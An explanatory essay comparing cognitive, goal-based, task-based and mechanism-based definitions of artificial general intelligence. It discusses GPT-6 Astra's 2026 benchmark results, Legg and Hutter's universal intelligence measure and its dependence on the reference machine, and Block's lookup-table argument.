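# Defining artificial general intelligence by cognitive abilities, by goals or by tasks

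## Four ways to define general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that is competent at many kinds of problems. The standard contrast is a chess engine, which beats every human player but can do nothing else. Most people who use the term also want the system to match humans, but they disagree about what it should match them in. Some researchers list mental abilities, such as reasoning, learning, memory and attention. Others ask how well the system achieves goals, or how much human work it can do, and a few care about the kind of process that runs inside it. The same machine can count as AGI under one of these definitions but not another.

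One example is GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate a computer as well as converse, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, and he closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, disagreed. He said he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities, and he expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026).

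Walsh judges by abilities, and by that standard one clear gap is enough to withhold the label. Astra does much better when judged by goals. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out even what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, and 62.7% in a plainer setup where it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. With the hidden reasoning preserved, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels.

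Results on paid work are mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use. Both scores were the highest in the company's comparison but well short of 100%, and they do not measure the share of paid work in the economy that the model can do.

People who care about the mechanism have the least evidence. ARC Prize saw Astra turn the games into compact symbolic models, with rules and its own shorthand. Marcus (2026), who has argued for such models for nearly a decade, welcomed this in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, a post he labels very tentative. He also complained that outsiders know little about how the system works.

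### What each kind of definition requires

A *cognitive definition* requires an AGI to have a stated set of mental abilities. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that an AGI should match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" (quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026). To specify these abilities, they took ten from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities by the correlations between test scores. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from August 2025, an overall score of 57%, as Fortune (2026) reported.

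A *goal-based definition* drops the list of abilities and looks at success. Intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", wrote Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*. An environment here is anything an agent acts on and receives observations and rewards from, so a game, a market and a kitchen all qualify. A system with no recognisable memory or reasoning would count as intelligent if it succeeded widely enough. (Their formal version, universal intelligence, adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments and gives the simpler ones more weight.)

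A *task-based definition* requires performance on a stated range of tasks or jobs. The best-known example is in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter's range is human work, whereas Legg and Hutter's goal-based definition includes environments that no human has met or would care about. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". This is a task-based definition rather than a cognitive one in the sense used here, because the word "cognitive" only limits which tasks count.

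A *mechanism-based definition* requires a particular kind of algorithm or internal process. One example would be "An AGI is a system that plans with an internal model of the world." Legg and Hutter's collection includes an older and stricter definition that, read literally, excludes every computer. The psychologist J. Peterson called intelligence "a biological mechanism" that combines the effects of many stimuli into a unified effect on behaviour.

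Predicting which mechanism will succeed is different from defining general intelligence by its mechanism. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his own company. That is a prediction about engineering, and someone with a purely goal-based definition could share it. It would become a definition only if LeCun refused to call a language model that succeeded at everything generally intelligent.

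### What a system computes and how it computes it

A definition in terms of memory and attention does not have to demand something like a human mind inside the machine. The reason lies in a distinction that the neuroscientist David Marr drew in his 1982 book *Vision* between three levels of describing an information-processing system. The computational level states what problem the system solves, that is, which output belongs to which input, and why. The algorithmic level gives the representations and steps that produce the output. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the steps.

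A child adding 17 and 25 with a pencil works on decimal digits from right to left and carries the ones, while a computer chip works on binary digits with transistors. Both get 42, so they do the same thing at the computational level, but they have little in common at the lower levels.

A cognitive definition can stay at Marr's top level, describing what a system accomplishes and leaving open how. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), written at Google DeepMind, cites Marr for this approach and divides general intelligence into ten broad mental abilities, or cognitive faculties. It defines memory as the ability to store and retrieve information over time, which both brain tissue and a file of notes can do. It defines attention as the ability to focus on particular aspects of a stimulus, a thought or a task. Engineers also use "attention" for a component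 of most language models, but having that component does not show that a system has the ability, and a system without it might still have the ability. DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI" framework (2023) also emphasizes performance and capabilities instead of the processes behind them, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure AI agents.

A cognitive definition need not be mechanism-based, but some of its entries may partly specify a mechanism. Burnell and colleagues describe reasoning as drawing valid conclusions "by applying logical principles", a phrase that describes how a system reaches its conclusions. A system that reached only valid conclusions by looking them up in an enormous table would pass any test of those conclusions, but it would hardly be applying principles. Metacognition, a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes, raises a similar difficulty.

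The common complaint that language models "only predict the next word" is incomplete under a cognitive definition, because the critic still has to name an ability that is missing. How a model works can still be evidence of what it can do. Marcus says he is less confident about what Astra can and cannot do without a clearer sense of how it works internally. A score covers only the cases somebody tried, and knowing the algorithm would help to predict the others.

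### The difference between a definition and a test

A definition states what a system has to be like, and a test produces evidence about whether the system is like that. The psychologist Edwin Boring equated the two in 1923 when he wrote that "intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests", a definition that Legg and Hutter include in their collection. If ARC-AGI-3 were the test, Boring's rule would count Astra as generally intelligent as soon as it reached 99.9%.

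ARC Prize rejects that inference about its own test. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the test's games cover only a small sample of those skills because they have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. Walsh objects that the test covers fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency but leaves out the rest of human intelligence.

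In practice, researchers use tasks to test systems against nearly every definition, which is one reason people confuse the four kinds. But the tasks serve a different purpose in each. Under a task-based definition, they are samples of what is being defined, so if the definition mentions bookkeeping, doing the books is part of being an AGI. Under a cognitive definition, they are evidence of an underlying ability. Repeating a list of words matters only as a sign of memory, and a reasoning test may measure recall instead if the answers were in the training data. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Burnell and colleagues list it among the main sources of uncertainty in any cognitive evaluation.

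Under a goal-based definition, the tasks are a few environments out of a vast number, so success in them may not carry over to the others. Tasks help least with a mechanism-based definition, since very different algorithms can give the same answers, and evaluators have to examine how the system produces them.

Task-based definitions can be tested most directly, but they have the same problem. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, argues that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that whoever makes the claim chooses the set. It adds that this choice does not make the result false.

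Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, went further, telling Information Age that a high benchmark score shows strong performance on that benchmark but cannot by itself show that a system has crossed into a different category of intelligence. That seems right. She also holds that nobody can yet judge Astra to be an AGI, because the term has no stable definition. This is true of AGI in general, but evidence can count once someone fixes a definition. If Walsh finds his eight-year-old's task, Astra does not match all human cognitive capabilities, whatever "AGI" comes to mean. Low scores need the same care as high ones, since the same model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%.

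### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about how molecular manufacturing and AI could set off an arms race. He meant machines that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Burnell and colleagues quote the definition without the words "industrial or military", which appear in the draft hosted by the Foresight Institute. The omitted words matter because Gubrud feared a war machine that runs without people.

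Gubrud's definition already mixes these kinds of definition. Reasoning with general knowledge is an ability, running a factory is a task, and complexity and speed are properties of the machinery. He added that such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious. He cared whether they could replace human brains in jobs such as running a mine or planning a battle, so the task-based part of his definition matters most.

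The phrase spread from a book on AI with broad, human-level capabilities. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin needed a title for it in about 2002 (Burnell and colleagues say 2001). Goertzel recalled in an interview, MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), that his working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too edgy because narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizazz but used it anyway. He learned of Gubrud's paper only later.

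In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel gives two reasons for avoiding the existing name "strong AI". Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built things like the chess computer Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He liked that "general" echoed the "g factor", the statistical factor behind people's tendency to do well on many mental tests if they do well on one. The name "AGI" was therefore linked to human psychology from the start, although Goertzel's own definition of intelligence, "achieving complex goals in complex environments", doesn't mention human abilities.

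That definition is one of the seventy-odd that Legg and Hutter gathered in 2007 from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Their collection includes all four kinds of definition. For example, a statement signed by 52 experts lists reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning, while the AI researcher Hassan Masum and his co-authors offer "doing well at a broad range of tasks". Legg and Hutter believed that many of the definitions say the same thing in different words, and identified three recurring features: an agent interacts with an environment, it can succeed at some goal, and it adapts to different goals and environments. Their own goal-based definition combines the three.

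Legg and Hutter leave learning and understanding implicit in that summary because these abilities enable an agent to succeed in many environments. A defender of cognitive definitions can accept that abilities help and still deny that success is all there is to intelligence. The psychologist Dean Simonton's entry comes close to both positions, defining intelligence as a cluster of cognitive abilities that lead to successful adaptation in a wide range of environments. Legg also co-authored DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework. This is consistent with his work with Hutter, since one can define intelligence as success at goals and still measure a machine's progress towards human level one ability at a time.

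### A grouping from 2026

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), an independent monograph, also sorts definitions of AGI into four families, which nearly match the kinds described here.

| Kind of definition | Nearest family in Kriuk | Main weakness, according to Kriuk |
|---|---|---|
| Task-based | Task-breadth: can do any intellectual task a human can | The list of tasks is open-ended, and a big enough pile of narrow skills can come close to passing |
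| Goal-based | Task-transfer, in part: can learn any intellectual task a human can | "Learning" is ambiguous: prompting, fine-tuning and full retraining might all count |
| Cognitive | Capability-ensemble: has each ability on a list | The list is never complete, and a bundle of narrow abilities may not amount to general intelligence |
| Mechanism-based | Unifying-mechanism: has one process from which the abilities emerge | The proposed mechanisms are often uncomputable or impossible to verify |

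The match in the second row is loose. Task-transfer definitions resemble goal-based ones because both favour systems that cope with problems their builders did not prepare them for. But task-transfer definitions require a system to acquire skills from a reasonable amount of experience, while goal-based measures count reward, so fast learning helps only if it increases reward. ARC Prize's definition belongs with the task-transfer ones because it requires human-level efficiency. Kriuk also puts "universal inductive inference" under mechanisms. That is fair for a definition that requires a system to reason in this way, but Legg and Hutter's measure can score any agent, regardless of how it works.

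Kriuk concludes that no family of definitions is satisfactory on its own. He promotes an alternative, an intermediate stage of "adaptive" systems that need no human-set tuning parameters, and this may make him quick to find fault with the rest. His individual objections still hold without that alternative.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sorts definitions into three groups: economic task completion, cognitive equivalence with a well-educated adult, and autonomous goal-pursuit. It has no group for definitions based on mechanisms, and its goal-based group requires a system to formulate its goals independently as well as pursue them. Legg and Hutter's framework has no such requirement. Its rewards come from the environment, so an agent that never set itself a goal could still get a high score.

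## Success at goals across all computable environments

The goal-based definition leaves open which goals count and how wide the range of environments must be. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, answered both questions with a formula that gives every agent a single number between 0 and 1. They wanted one scale for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, so they left out anything specific to human bodies, senses or ways of thinking. An IQ score would not work as this scale because it only compares people with each other.

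### Agents, environments and rewards

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent, π, is any rule that takes the whole history so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. The environment, μ, is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. The framework doesn't restrict how either rule works internally, so π can be a computer program or a person pressing buttons.

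Legg and Hutter use reward to give an agent its goal, because they did not want to assume that every agent understands language. Similarly, a trainer cannot explain to a dog what it is supposed to do, but can give it food when it does the right thing. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is always to collect reward, but what earns the reward depends on the environment. It might be winning a game or solving a puzzle.

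Their example is the Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is one dollar or nothing. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is to guess one every time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count can notice and change its guess.

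When rewards are added up, which of two agents scores higher can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Researchers usually discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but someone has to choose that rate. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment has its own time preference built in.

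The Two Coins Game breaks this rule as it stands, because it can pay out forever. It would fit if the first round paid half a dollar, the second a quarter, and so on. Always guessing one head would then earn 0.5 in total on average, and always guessing zero heads would earn 0.25. This expected total is the agent's value in the environment:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

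Here $r_i$ is the reward in round i, and **E** stands for the average over all the ways the interaction could go.

### Weighting environments by simplicity

Legg and Hutter take the "wide range" to be every computable environment, meaning every one whose probabilities a computer program could work out. These environments can involve chance, since a short program can state the odds of a fair coin even though no program can predict how it will land. They also argue that a computer could in principle simulate everything in known physics, so the real world should be in the set.

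The set of computable environments is infinite, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter weight them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns should do well on average, so simple environments get more weight.

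They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity K of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it on a fixed computer, called the *reference machine*. The reference machine has to be a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can simulate any other. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long irregular string usually has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string will print it. The computable environments form a numbered list, so an environment's complexity is the complexity of its number.

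An environment of complexity K gets the weight $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit halves it. At complexity 3 the weight is one eighth, and at complexity 20 it is about one in a million. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon), is the weighted sum of its values:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

E is the set of all computable environments with bounded total reward. (The No Free Lunch theorem, which treats all problems as equally likely, does not apply to this sum because the weights are unequal.)

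An environment can be complex in this sense without being difficult, since it can have intricate rules and still pay full reward whatever the agent does. Success in a single environment can also be luck. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins the note in every round except the 13th, when it makes him pull out a gun and shoot. A player who doesn't notice the pattern might say "No" in that round and survive. This kind of luck adds little to the sum, because an environment with an arbitrary exception takes longer to describe than the same environment without it.

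### Memory and planning as means to reward

Legg and Hutter check the formula against a series of simple agents. Leaving aside agents that try to fail, an agent that acts at random scores lowest. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment with a small weight and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else.

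A basic learner beats both. It keeps a table of how much reward followed each action after each observation, picks the action with the best entry 90% of the time and picks a random action otherwise. This method is crude, but it can exploit some regularity in almost every environment.

An environment that rewards the agent only when its action differs from its previous one requires memory. The best policy is to alternate between "up" and "down", which the basic learner cannot do because its table does not include its own last action. A learner whose table covers the last two rounds can learn this policy as well as everything the basic learner can, so its total is higher.

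An environment modelled on a playground slide rewards planning. In round k, resting at the bottom gives a reward of $2^{-k-4}$. Climbing gives nothing, but the agent then slides down in round k+1 and receives $2^{-k-1}$. An agent that always rests collects 1/16 in total, while one that climbs at every opportunity collects 1/3. Both table learners consider only the next reward, so they stay at the bottom except when a random move takes them up. A learner that adds up its estimates for the next two rewards will climb.

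This is how the measure accommodates the abilities that cognitive definitions list. Legg and Hutter call intelligence the *effect* of such capacities. Memory raises an agent's score only in environments where remembering pays, and an ability that no human has would count in the same way. So would an enormous table of stored answers. (The "reward is enough" hypothesis goes further, predicting that the abilities will emerge from the pursuit of reward.)

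Humans may not score highly under the formula. Legg and Hutter note that much of the human brain specialises in processing input from human senses, and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. This complicates using the formula to define *human-level* AGI.

### AIXI and the limits of computation

AIXI, which Hutter had designed several years earlier, gets the highest possible score because he and Legg derived the measure from the theory of AIXI. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives each the weight $2^{-K}$. After every observation, it updates these weights by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities based on evidence.

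AIXI then chooses an action by looking ahead. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) writes this calculation as alternating steps of taking the best action and averaging over what the environment might send back, until the end of the agent's lifetime. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring because, as *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) explains, it tries something new when the information is likely to bring enough reward later. No other agent has a higher weighted average reward across environments, though AIXI does not get the highest reward in every one.

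Nobody can build AIXI or compute an exact score for any agent, because both require knowing each environment's complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Confirming that length means ruling out every shorter program, but some of those will still be running, and no general procedure can determine which of them will ever stop. Even if all the complexities were known, looking ahead over every possible future would be infeasible.

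Legg and Hutter do not think this counts against the definition, which they compare with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, and no finite set of tests can confirm that. If they defined it as one that passes a particular set of tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. The comparison is a good defence of a definition that goes beyond any set of tests, but it does not help anyone find out how a particular machine scores.

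AIXI also cannot consider a world that contains itself or another AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment and can reason about others like themselves.

### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

The formula still leaves one choice open, the machine used to measure complexity. Complexity is the length of a program, and that length depends on which machine runs the program.

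Suppose chess has complexity 10, and a chess specialist scores 1 in chess and 0 everywhere else. Its total is $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. A generalist scores 0.6 in each of two other games, with complexities 2 and 3, and 0 everywhere else. Its total is 0.6 × (1/4 + 1/8) = 0.225, more than 200 times the specialist's total.

A second reference machine could set up a game of chess whenever a program begins with 1, which would give chess a complexity of 1. When a program begins with 0, the machine would run the rest exactly as the first machine does. It would still be universal, since it could run everything the first one can with one extra bit.

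| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of chess | 1/1024 | 1/2 |
| Weights of the other two games | 1/4 and 1/8 | 1/8 and 1/16 |
| Specialist's total | about 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Generalist's total | 0.225 | about 0.11 |

The specialist now wins, although neither agent has changed. The generalist would lose even if it earned 0.6 in every environment other than chess. The weights sum to at most 1, so those environments share at most 0.5 and would add at most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to its score.

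Legg and Hutter knew that the machine mattered, but they expected the effect to be small. They relied on the invariance theorem, which guarantees that changing the machine alters every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. The theorem holds here too, but a fixed number of bits in the complexity is a fixed *factor* in the weight. The complexity of chess fell by nine bits, which multiplied its weight by 512. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), a paper on systems that learn to predict, derives a limit of $4^c$ on the factor for normalised weights, where c is the constant in bits. For ten bits, the limit is about a million.

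A system that only makes predictions can live with this, since it makes some extra mistakes and then recovers. An agent may never recover, because its actions determine what it gets to see. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how badly this can go. (A prior is the set of weights that an agent starts with.)

Leike and Hutter's main construction is the *dogmatic prior*. It takes any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and uses a machine that puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward again once the agent deviates. They call that outcome hell. With this prior, AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. Because it never deviates, it never learns that deviating would not have led to hell. If the policy predicts only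 one bit in three correctly, AIXI does worse than random guessing.

It follows that an AIXI built with one machine can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score when another machine sets the weights. Rigging the measure against a given AIXI is even easier. Someone who knows its first action can put nearly all the weight on an environment where that action leads to hell and any other action earns full reward forever. Conversely, every computable policy, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine.

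Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". This is striking because Hutter also co-wrote the 2007 paper, which listed objectivity among the measure's properties and predicted that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. The 2015 theorems do not refute that prediction, because the machines in the proofs are contrived. They do show that a high score on one machine does not guarantee a high score on another, since AIXI is the most capable possible agent on its own machine but can score near the bottom on a different one.

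Nobody has found a principled way to exclude contrived machines. One proposal is to require that a short program translate between the chosen machine and a standard one, but Leike and Hutter point out that somebody then has to choose the standard. By their bounds, the translation also gets longer as the dogma gets more complicated, so a limit on length would exclude elaborate dogmas more easily than a simple one such as "do nothing". In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable answer.

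Averaging over all the machines does not solve the problem either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that such averages give the same class of priors as picking a single machine, so choosing the weights for the average replaces choosing the machine. The measure is therefore relative. Every agent has an exact score once a machine is fixed, but a claim that one agent is more intelligent than another is incomplete unless it specifies the machine.

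### A test made of random programs

Contrived reference machines can ruin the ranking, but ordinary ones might not. Legg and Veness (2011) looked for evidence in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* by building a usable test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Their reference machine runs a slightly extended version of BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols.

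Legg and Veness avoid calculating complexity in their test by generating BF programs at random, symbol by symbol, and using each one as an environment. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so simple environments automatically count for more. In each round the program reads the agent's actions and writes out a reward and an observation. They throw out programs that exceed 1,000 steps in a round, because they cannot tell whether these would ever finish. They also run every program twice, the second time with the sign of its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages zero.

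They tested six agents:

- Random, which ignores everything
- Freq, which picks the action with the best average reward so far, apart from occasional random tries
- three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation
- MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI that learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

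In episodes of 100,000 rounds, the scores rose in the order Legg and Veness expected, from Random through Freq and the Q-learners to MC-AIXI. In shorter episodes MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. More planning effort consistently raised its score. Letting its predictions depend on more of the recent history helped at first but seemed to stop helping at a depth of eight, though the error bars were too wide to be sure.

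These results support the claim that planning and memory raise the score, but they are weaker evidence about how the choice of reference machine affects it. Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the tape and swapped the order of reward and observation, and the results stayed qualitatively the same. But those are small changes to one language, and Legg and Veness count the whole study as a single data point. They expect a machine resembling the programming language Lisp to favour environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog to favour environments with logical rules, but they tested neither.

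The sampled environments are also strange. Almost 40% of the acceptable programs had ten symbols or fewer, and the very shortest of these were not interesting. Once programs reached about 30 symbols, many of the environments looked incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. They also mention a 2011 experiment by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in which humans did no better than a simple Q-learner in small environments with randomly connected states. Legg and Veness suspect that random structure suits algorithms better than people. If so, a score of this kind depends heavily on whether the environments resemble the world people live in.

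### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Most recent work keeps the weighted sum but questions the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the assumption that simpler environments are more likely. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which compares intelligence with energy use, replaces the infinite sum with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. Anyone can compute this sum, but somebody has to choose the tasks and weights, so the result is close to a task-based definition.

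*What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a survey, calls the measure "highly subjective" and attributes this to the measure's treatment of intelligence as a property of software. Software affects the world only through an interpreter that runs it, and a different interpreter can turn the same software into a different agent. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) treats this as a smaller problem. It proposes that everyone agree on one standard machine as a "Schelling point", an option that people converge on because it stands out. The exact choice would then matter little. Agreement would make scores comparable, as agreeing on the metre makes lengths comparable, but it would not show that the agreed weights favour the more intelligent agent, which was the question in the chess example.

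Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. As one remedy, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from sources of interest and training a general predictor on it. They also consider restricting the environments to tasks of "current and future human interest", either strictly or by giving such tasks more weight. A strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. These changes would make the measure more relevant to people, but it would lose the independence from human concerns that Legg and Hutter originally wanted.

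Their paper defines AGI informally as median human performance on most cognitive tasks. It does not use the formula to decide what counts as AGI, and it describes its use of the score as "not literal". The formula would not have given them a threshold anyway, because its scores form a continuum with AIXI at the upper end, and no point on it corresponds to "general".

Other proposals change more than the weights. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) bases a broader definition on generating new examples of a concept from given ones, and recovers Legg and Hutter's measure as one facet of it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) measures the computational capacity that makes it possible to achieve goals, without specifying any goals. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six definitions, including reward optimisation and adaptation to an environment,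 by how closely they match the ordinary concept and how exact, fruitful and simple they are. He prefers prediction, but finds that it does not explain by itself how a system benefits from what it foresees. He therefore adds the ability to gain from predictions, which comes close to bringing goals back in.

### Whether a language model has goals

Goal-based definitions are older than the formula. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, last revised in November 2007, the computer scientist John McCarthy calls intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He says there is "not yet" a solid definition that does not depend on human intelligence, because nobody could say in general which computational procedures to call intelligent. Legg and Hutter, in a paper dated a month later, avoid this difficulty by judging only results, not procedures.

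Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward), took up McCarthy's definition in his 2020 commentary *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence", and that large language models fall short. In his view, they mimic people rather than work out what to do, and they have no ground truth, meaning nothing in the world shows them whether what they said was right.

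Legg and Hutter's formula, by contrast, does not require an agent to have goals of its own. They count any rule that turns a history into an action as an agent. A language model that reads a log of observations and rewards and writes down its next move therefore has a score, whether or not it wants anything. Their informal discussion is stricter and describes an agent with an objective "that it actively pursues". They add that without an objective an agent's intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

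Sutton's objection is strongest against a model trained only to predict text, because the model's guess about the next word of a document does not change the document. The objection is weaker once developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for things like correct answers or finished tasks, and weaker still when the model acts in an environment that responds. GPT-6 Astra achieved goals by McCarthy's standard when it won the games of ARC-AGI-3, though only within those games.

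Genewein and colleagues argue that AIXI, as a learning algorithm, should be compared with a language model's architecture together with its training algorithm. A trained model should instead be compared with an AIXI that has already seen the same training data. They regard the predictor produced by training on text as one part of a general agent, to which AIXI's design would add explicit planning. They consider it an open question whether today's agent software supplies that planning or models learn it implicitly from reinforcement learning.

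Sutton has since estimated that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Continuous learning also matters under Legg and Hutter's formula, because an agent's value in an environment counts reward over the whole interaction. A model that is no longer trained after release can still adapt using what fits in its working text and notes, but it will lose reward in environments that require it to learn more than these can hold.

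## Whether the algorithm inside matters

Goal-based definitions judge an agent only by its results. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that results are not enough to show intelligence. He imagined a machine that converses sensibly by looking up stored replies, and he thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster".

### A machine that looks up its replies

Block argued against a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Because judges can be gullible, he strengthened the definition by removing the judge. In his version, a system is intelligent, meaning able to think or reason, if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

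He then described a machine that meets this definition. Its programmers list every conversation that can be typed within an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. The list is finite because the number of words and the time are limited. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write whatever Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine picks a conversation that begins with it and types the second sentence. After the person replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with all three sentences and types the fourth, and so on.

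The argument has three premises:

1. If the definition is right, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to every series of remarks is intelligent.
2. A lookup machine could have that capacity, at least for conversations up to some fixed length.
3. The lookup machine is not intelligent.

Block concludes that the definition is wrong and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

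Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Block supports it with the example of Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Similarly, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. But Block says the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its processing would still be too simple, so his argument does not depend on where the replies came from. He admits that he cannot say much about the "richness" of processing it lacks.

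Block's conclusion is also weaker than a mechanism-based definition, because it excludes one kind of processing without requiring any other. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent just because their minds work differently from ours.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that the reason is its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If that is right, a behavioural definition could still work, provided it described the behaviour better.

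### The size of the table

Suppose the questioner can say 1,000 sensible things at each turn. The machine must store 1,000 replies for the first turn and a million for the second, because the right reply to the second remark may depend on the first. A conversation of 20 turns needs 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, replies. At 27 turns the total passes 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

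Block's own estimate is much larger. He assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and 100 sentences in an hour-long conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. If the machine stored one reply to each remark, only the questioner's 50 sentences would multiply the possibilities, but there would still be 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the definition is a claim about the concept of intelligence. A definition of life that included paper clips would be wrong even if no one had a better one. He also suggests that if matter were infinitely divisible, the table might fit into a space the size of a human head.

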